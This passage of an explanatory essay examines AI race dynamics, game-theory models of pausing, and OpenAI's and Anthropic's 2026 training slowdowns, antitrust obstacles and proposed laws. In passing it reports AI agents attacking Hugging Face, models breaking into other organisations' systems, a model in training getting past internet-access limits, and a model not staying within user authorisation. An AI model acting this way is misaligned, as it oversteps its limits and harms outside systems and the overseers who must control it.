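An agreed pause is harder to reach in a deadlock than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies have no shared interest in an agreement. Their interests conflict with those of the public, whose losses in a disaster are not counted in any company's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that gave some weight to those losses would be more willing to pace development. If firms will not do so voluntarily, a law would have to require it.

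### What rivals can see

Developers learn about each other mostly from released models, and a company may have a better model that it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a developer that cheats can race unseen and build a lead that is permanent by the time its rival responds. In the middle zone, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

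The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers used above, cutting the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 makes that delay about seven times shorter. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, pacing can be sustained however long the delay is, because racing in secret would be too dangerous for the cheater. No amount of openness is enough to sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

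This gives companies a commercial reason to accept Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators should work inside each of them. An evaluator who can see unreleased models shortens the delay. A company that lets one in therefore makes it safer for its rivals to hold back, which also protects the company.

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard of continuing reaches the percentage rate at which continuing would raise a firm's profits. At that point a firm would choose to stop even if its rival already had, so the first to stop can count on the other to follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, this reasoning fails, and they may race until a disaster is certain.

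In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring does not always help when trust is moderate, because a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

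These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned about each other's skill before making a single choice. The firms here learn about each other's conduct and can respond to it. Real developers receive both kinds of information. Test scores show a leader how close its rivals are, which may encourage it to cut corners. A pause depends instead on knowing whether a rival is training a new model, which evaluators could in principle report without publishing test scores.

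### The prize and the shared danger

If rivals race, it may be because each wants to win or because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these causes. Gan considers three laboratories in the period after AI can automate AI engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to devote to research into more capable models. The earlier it finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

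Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, in which racing at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The table shows the effects of changing the laboratories' incentives or imposing rules on them. The durations in the second and third rows follow from Gan's formula.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
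|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with 5% of compute on safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with 25% of compute on safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% |

If the laboratories are required to do more safety work, they race harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If a common rule also controls their speed, the same 25% safety share lowers the probability to 4.1%.

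Under the common rule, the laboratories would almost stop capability research out of self-interest, since Gan chooses the research share that maximises their combined value and ignores everyone else's losses. Progress would still continue because Gan assumes that available compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a substantial amount. If the laboratories could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

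The contest for the prize appears to matter most. Removing it lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would achieve. But this share depends on which of the two causes one removes first. If each laboratory already counts all the danger it adds, the probability is 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

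If the original probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains to weaken the contest, and making developers liable for the harm they cause so that they take more of the danger into account. Which remedy should come first depends on the original probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

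Gan calls the numbers illustrative. For this scenario, Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore cannot be evidence that competition is this strong. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, they would not slow down at all, whether racing or following a common rule, because a delay would only prolong their exposure to danger.

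### The number of developers

Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, but the United States alone has five main developers. In Gan's calculations, two laboratories would race even with a 53% probability of catastrophe, three with 75%, and four or five with 81%. Each additional laboratory gives the others another rival whose prize they can take, and reduces the share of the total danger that each has to worry about.

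Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. In their model, if the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. A merger could therefore make restraint easier, but it would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

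The number of firms matters less if each can see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their reasoning about firms that can see one another stop extends to any number of firms. The first firm to stop knows that the second will see it stop and can expect the third to follow, and so on to the last firm, which prefers to stop once it is alone. But the argument fails if even one firm cannot be observed or does not believe in the danger.

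A laboratory that slows down alone can still reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This contradicts the claim that one laboratory's restraint changes nothing, but the reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The result depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller one, the others might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

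### Whether developers believe in the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the laboratories in Gan's all know how likely a catastrophe is. Real developers disagree about the probability and act on their own beliefs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects some of their statements. Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of AI doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero". Most heads of Western frontier companies, though not Musk or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

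By the standard in that essay, a 10% risk of doom makes the race a stag hunt if the leaders think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. They were still racing, but that is consistent with either a stag hunt in which nobody trusts the others to stop or a prisoner's dilemma. People who infer from the race alone that no developer would accept a joint pause are assuming that it is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what they need to prove.

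Disagreement about the danger is itself an obstacle to a pause, because the less worried developer can decide the outcome for both. In the worked example, suppose that one developer puts its loss from a catastrophe at 4 and the other puts its loss at 10. The first will race even if it is assured that the second will pause, because it still does better by racing. The second would join a pause, but it knows that the first will race, so it races too.

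If the second developer expected to lose 20, it would pause alone, and the first would have the market to itself. So persuading the most worried developers to worry more may only remove them from the race. An agreement requires the least worried developers to change their minds and the others to know that they have. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect countries to go on accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side recognises the dangers and knows that the other does too.

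## What happened when laboratories slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026, for between about a week and several weeks at a time, and both are still at the frontier. This is a weak test of the claim that competitors replace any developer that slows down, because the slowdowns were short, most other work continued, and rivals were holding back too.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

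In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. Since 2023, it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. Under the rewritten policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

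Anthropic's reasons were close to the premise that a developer that abstains alone falls behind and the technology arrives anyway. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also be less able to do safety research, which requires frontier models to study. So pausing alone could hurt Anthropic and make the world less safe. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company with a large lead, which can stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumes.

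The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but the next voluntary pause began about five months later.

### What stopped and what went on

OpenAI slowed down in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had never before paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of what OpenAI stopped that summer was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

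| Developer | Dates | What stopped | What went on | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, all products | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests | To check safeguards and the models' behaviour first |
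| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | To improve security and alignment |
| OpenAI | Late September to 1 October | Training, testing and other tool-using work with its most capable models | Sales of released models | A model in training had got past limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released 17 November | The model did not keep reliably to what users had authorised |
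| Anthropic | November to January, or longer | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

At least some frontier training at OpenAI was on hold for more than five weeks, longer than the "two-week pause" reported in headlines. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on 20 July the company shut down a service that its training runs used, and it held back its largest run until 28 August. But OpenAI told readers of its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

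The September pause was broader and shorter. The incident behind it happened on 20 September and OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off the models' internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days. It was unilateral in the strict sense, because OpenAI set the condition for ending it and decided for itself when it had met it.

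Anthropic described its training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later delayed its next model until January. Unlike the other slowdowns, this one was not prompted by an incident, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

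The delay may be consistent with the February policy. On 9 November, Anthropic's newest model led Epoch AI's index by five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. A company with that lead could lose six weeks and still be ahead, at least until a rival released something better.

### Compute that moved to other work

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

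These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing stopped. If A is the computing for Astra-class models and O is the rest, then 0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A. O was therefore about 2.9 times A, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing, it will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

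Hardly any chips were idle in the week after 7 August, so critics of a pause cannot use the August slowdown as evidence that pausing leaves hardware unused. Supporters, however, cannot assume that progress slowed in proportion to the restrictions, because researchers may have learned things from the other models that they later applied to Astra's successors. A pause meant to slow the whole frontier would therefore have to cover more than one class of model. The week was also a mild case, because the shutdown of 20 July had already sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning, and most of the Astra computing between then and 6 August was used to test safety and security improvements.

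### What the rivals did

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed the pause in its own training environments.

Meta seemed to be going the other way, a contrast PYMNTS drew in its headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. But he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so a company can evidently oppose a general slowdown and still hold back its own model.

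Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Another model in the series, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the Artificial Analysis index until Anthropic overtook it in November. A rival therefore passed OpenAI on one measure that autumn, but the September pause probably had little to do with it, because frontier models take months to train and the pause lasted less than two weeks.

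Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The laboratories had no formal agreement, but by mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each held something back. This makes 2026 a problematic test of the claim about displacement, which concerns a developer that slows down while its rivals carry on.

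Siegler also mentions that cynics might say the leading laboratories wanted to keep out competitors, limit their spending before a stock-market listing, or hide a shortage of computing capacity. If the reason was spending or a computing shortage, OpenAI gave up less than it appeared to, because it would have slowed down anyway. The August measurements are some evidence against the spending explanation, since OpenAI moved its chips to other work and kept using nearly all of them.

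### Signs of cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that the company's September pause had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI is well placed to know, but it also has a reason to emphasize these setbacks. The November statement argues for safety standards across the industry, and that argument is stronger if a company loses out by being careful alone.

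OpenAI's new monitoring continues after the pauses, and the company estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," Mia Glaese, who leads the company's alignment work, told TIME in an August interview, according to Forkast.

The rankings show little damage to OpenAI's position. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the summer pause, and declared the start of "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index and kept it for more than nine weeks, compared with a median of about seven for earlier leaders. It did less well at launch on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 61, according to figures quoted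 by the software developer Simon Willison. That was level with OpenAI's previous model, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Four days later Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. Because Astra's position could change that much in four days, the index is too coarse to detect the effect of a two-week pause.

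OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the quarter that contained both training pauses, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The company's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but shrank relative to revenue.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage) stopped growing after September. At the end of November it was $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on a weak debut for GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

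That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November and was on sale for only two of the roughly nine weeks in question. For the rest, OpenAI was selling the September model, since it had shelved GPT-6.1, which was planned for October. The cancelled release, rather than either of the pauses in training, is therefore the best candidate for a measurable cost of caution in 2026. If the forecast was about $62 billion, the shortfall was about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. The cancelled release probably accounts for only part of this, since Anthropic was also competing hard for business customers, both companies had cut some prices, and cheaper Chinese models were gaining ground. GPT-6.1 might also have disappointed customers if OpenAI had released it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's admission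 that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", which businesses care about too.

Investors became more cautious about OpenAI. It had set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The analysts in that article discuss whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending on data centres, and none mentions the pauses. Anthropic's share price is a slightly better test of how investors react to a delay, because they had just heard about one. The shares were trading 45% above their listing price in the week that Amodei announced a six-week delay. Many other things affect a newly listed share, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

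### Contracts and shareholders

A company that wants to slow down is under pressure partly because of promises it has already made. In December 2025, Amodei explained that AI companies must decide years in advance how much computing capacity to buy. A company that buys too little cannot serve its customers, and one that buys too much may go bankrupt, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* (2025) reports.

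OpenAI has since committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, this would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue in November. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that this capital is a bet on speed, and so "will not let the companies slow down either".

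That conclusion is too strong for a short pause, as the events of 2026 show. The contracts oblige a company to pay for computing capacity but not to train new models with it, so during a pause the company could use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research. Revenue from existing models would then have to cover the payments. It would need to grow several times over, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months when customers had no new model they liked. Under these contracts, a company could therefore pause for weeks quite easily, but pausing for years would be very expensive unless suppliers agreed to renegotiate or a law released the company from its obligations.

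Rosenbacke and colleagues also saw Anthropic's coming stock-market listing as a source of pressure. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing. Public shareholders can sell when growth disappoints, and a lower share price hurts managers whose wealth is in shares. But a listing also provides cash, which makes it easier to wait, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven days later. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about three years of operating losses at the recent rate, though its computing bills are due to rise. Neither company had to copy its rivals at once or close, unlike the undercut manufacturer in Marx's example.

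### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also reward caution. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then push the others to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

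This fits Alchian's account of selection. If skilled researchers prefer careful employers, careful companies will do better, even if nobody else in the industry cares about safety. This is more plausible in AI than in most industries because so few people can do the work. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", so at least some researchers do act on such concerns. But most of the evidence that rivals respond comes from Amodei, whose company benefits if people believe it.

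One fairly clear case came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says it has not entirely held up in practice. The laboratories let evaluators in but have not given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

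Mowshowitz also argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, which may give rival companies a false idea of what recruits care about. He thinks this usually does good, even though the preferences candidates express in interviews partly reflect their wish to be hired. He also points out that Anthropic is competing on capabilities as well as safety. It builds ever better models in order to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to build better models too. This is worthwhile only if the leading safety practices are good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks they are still woefully inadequate.

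Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still have some of the same influence. Mowshowitz takes the last point as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard. If a company could set an example from second place, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing, which would weaken the February argument for keeping up with rivals.

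Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice.

The prospects for a pause depend on whether rivals would copy a slowdown, which would set them back more than letting in an evaluator. There is little sign so far that they would. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer, but each had discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which explains the timing better than imitation does. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing shared standards but did not announce a delay of its own.

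### From weeks to years

The slowdowns refute the claim that no developer will ever stop frontier training unilaterally. OpenAI did so twice in three months. It found a way to restart, its investors did not revolt, and it released a record-setting model between the two pauses. But OpenAI was protecting itself, because its own systems had failed and another failure could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. The slowdowns are much weaker evidence that a company would pause because of a danger that its rivals were also creating.

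The 2026 slowdowns are also weak evidence of how severely competition punishes a pause. In the earlier example, a developer with 30% of a market stops while its rivals gain on it at the rate Δ. If Δ is 1 a year, which is fast, a two-week pause reduces its share to 29.2% and a six-week pause to 27.6%. If Δ is 0.2, the shares are 29.8% and 29.5%. After two weeks the two cases differ by about 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the business. After two years they would differ by 17 points. People who believe competition is fierce and people who believe it is mild should therefore both have expected roughly what happened in 2026.

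Delays of two or six weeks are also too short to detect in a single model's capability score. Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year, or about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six, while a single model's score has a margin of error of around three points.

A longer pause would also have effects that a short one does not. OpenAI could launch Astra soon after its summer pause because it had already done most of the training. A company that stopped for a year would run out of finished models to release, and if customers reacted as they did in October and November, its revenue would stop growing while its computing bills rose. Some researchers might leave for companies that were still training. With recursive self-improvement, rivals' lead would grow faster each month. These effects apply mainly to a company that pauses alone. In a general pause, its rivals would have no new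 models either and its researchers could not find frontier work elsewhere, but it would still have to pay its computing bills.

Anthropic's delay will eventually provide somewhat better evidence. It is three times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause and affects the most expensive stage of training, and Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up only part of the lost time, according to UA.News. If pretraining begins in January and takes as long as Fithian estimates Astra's training took, it will finish between May and July 2027. Customers will only then be able to compare the model with whatever rivals built in the meantime.

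## Company agreements and laws that bind every developer

A law that restrained every AI developer could change how they compete, much as one did for the Staffordshire potteries. In 1863, potters there asked for a law to limit children's working hours, and the next year Parliament extended the Factory Acts to their trade. Many manufacturers had called shorter hours impossible because clay takes so long to prepare and dry, but according to a factory inspectors' report that Marx quotes in *Capital*, new methods had solved both problems within sixteen months. The potters still competed, but no longer by working children longer than their neighbours did. AI companies might also restrain themselves by agreement, but in the United States that could be illegal.

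### How a common rule changes competition

At OpenAI, monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work itself. At that rate, a company that monitored everything could do only 83% as much work (1/1.2) as a rival that had the same number of chips and monitored nothing. A law requiring both to monitor everything would slow both to 83%, so neither would lose ground to the other. If Δ in the replicator equation is the rate at which careless developers gain on careful ones, an effective law would remove the problem because no careless developers would be left.

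Companies bound by the same rules would compete to comply at the lowest cost. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of their work, a company that cut this to 10% could do 9% more work than its rivals on the same budget. And if developers had to prove each model safe before training a better one, the company with the best safety research could start training its next model first.

But the same pressure also gives companies a reason to pass the checks by any means. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept another for its real decisions.

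### How developers could escape it

A law that applied only to training inside a country would encourage developers to train abroad, so it would also have to cover anyone who sold models in that country. Moving would be slow, since a frontier data centre needs vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Foreign rivals would be outside the law from the start. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that this is one reason Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

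Exemptions are another risk. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which spares smaller ones the expense. But the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so if a law held the leaders back for a year, an exempt company could overtake them. A law could prevent this by covering developers based on how capable their models are instead of how large the company is.

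Enforcement matters too. A company that considers only its profits will obey a rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the regulator catches half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion. The gain is also larger when everyone else obeys, because the cheater then has the frontier to itself. So the better a rule works, the more a single violator stands to gain.

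A testing rule can fail even if everyone obeys it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed framework in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to finish its tests on time. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

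### Why a joint slowdown may count as collusion

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations, because it can hurt customers as much as an agreement to raise prices. The US government applied the same reasoning to the pace of innovation in 1969, when it sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled later that year.

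In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to the one AI companies would make, that they were protecting the public. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make that exception. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition lawyers fear a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement.

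The Sherman Act does not forbid rivals from behaving alike if they have not agreed to do so. Two firms could follow Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile without any agreement. But they would have to see each other's progress, and exchanging confidential information about unreleased models may give a court evidence of collusion. It would be safer for the firms to learn of each other's progress from outside evaluators, if those evaluators published their findings.

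Laws against collusion are some evidence that all the rivals in a market can be held back, since governments would have little reason to forbid something that never works. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year. Much of this research covers cartels that the authorities discovered, so the average may not hold for cartels in general. But five main developers are few enough to make an agreement practicable, at least within one country.

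### The suit in California

Subscribers sued four of those developers in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

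The plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. According to ChinaTechNews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), they also cite the July letter from frontier employees as an earlier stage. They object to rivals replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" in the complaint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

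The evidence of an agreement looks weak. The executives publicly endorsed a direction, but nobody named a speed or a date, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which seems hard because OpenAI and Anthropic both released record-setting models that autumn. Even a weak case can deter companies from agreeing to anything firmer, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

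None of the companies immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Three days after the filing, the case was only a complaint on behalf of a proposed class. Antitrust class actions often take years, so the companies may have to decide how closely to cooperate before a court rules on what is legal.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Huamani reports. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public the confidence it wanted.

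Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Companies can already do a good deal under existing law. The government will review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge it, and in 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that sharing information about cybersecurity threats would not normally be a problem. If the companies only want to compare safety methods, an exemption may add little except protection for conversations that should not take place.

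An agreement between AI companies to pause development would restrict what competitors produce, and a favourable government review would not stop customers from suing under antitrust law. The companies would need an antitrust exemption or a law that ordered them to stop. The US government granted such an exemption in 2020, for example, when it used the Defense Production Act to protect companies from antitrust liability while they coordinated supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An exemption that allowed only a pause of fixed length, under public supervision, would give the companies less room for other kinds of collusion than a general waiver for "safety".

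### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

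The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". None of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. The accord therefore poses little antitrust risk, but it also gives a company that slows down no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

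### Three proposals for firmer limits

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 go further than the accord. They differ most in what they would stop and who would enforce them.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it would stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies | Training, internal use or release that poses unacceptable risk, and early use of a much more capable model to build the next | Government regulators, with licensed outside testers |
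| Altman and Brockman's standards | Companies under shared standards | Models beyond a capability limit, or past a threshold without adequate safeguards | Left open |
| The Casar–Sanders bill | Any person or organisation | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development until rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Under Amodei's first three principles, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, undergo compulsory tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, and accept embedded evaluators, whom Diario TI compares to bank supervisors. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. The last two principles concern speed.

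One of them addresses recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, though it could immediately use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The comparison is apt because the rule would matter most if development became very fast. If AI could build its own successor in two weeks, a company with no limit could go through 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait after each generation would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait to three or four. Today, when a frontier model takes months to train, the same wait would slow a developer much less because it could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI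 objects in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, which Amodei admits is much less than he wants the law to require. The difference fits the theory of common rules fairly well, since a company can accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

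Amodei prefers his fifth principle to a limit on compute. It would block training or deployment past capability thresholds until safety caught up. He doesn't suggest specific thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation of this kind will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, an agency would have to either guess or stop everything above a certain level.

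### OpenAI's capability limits

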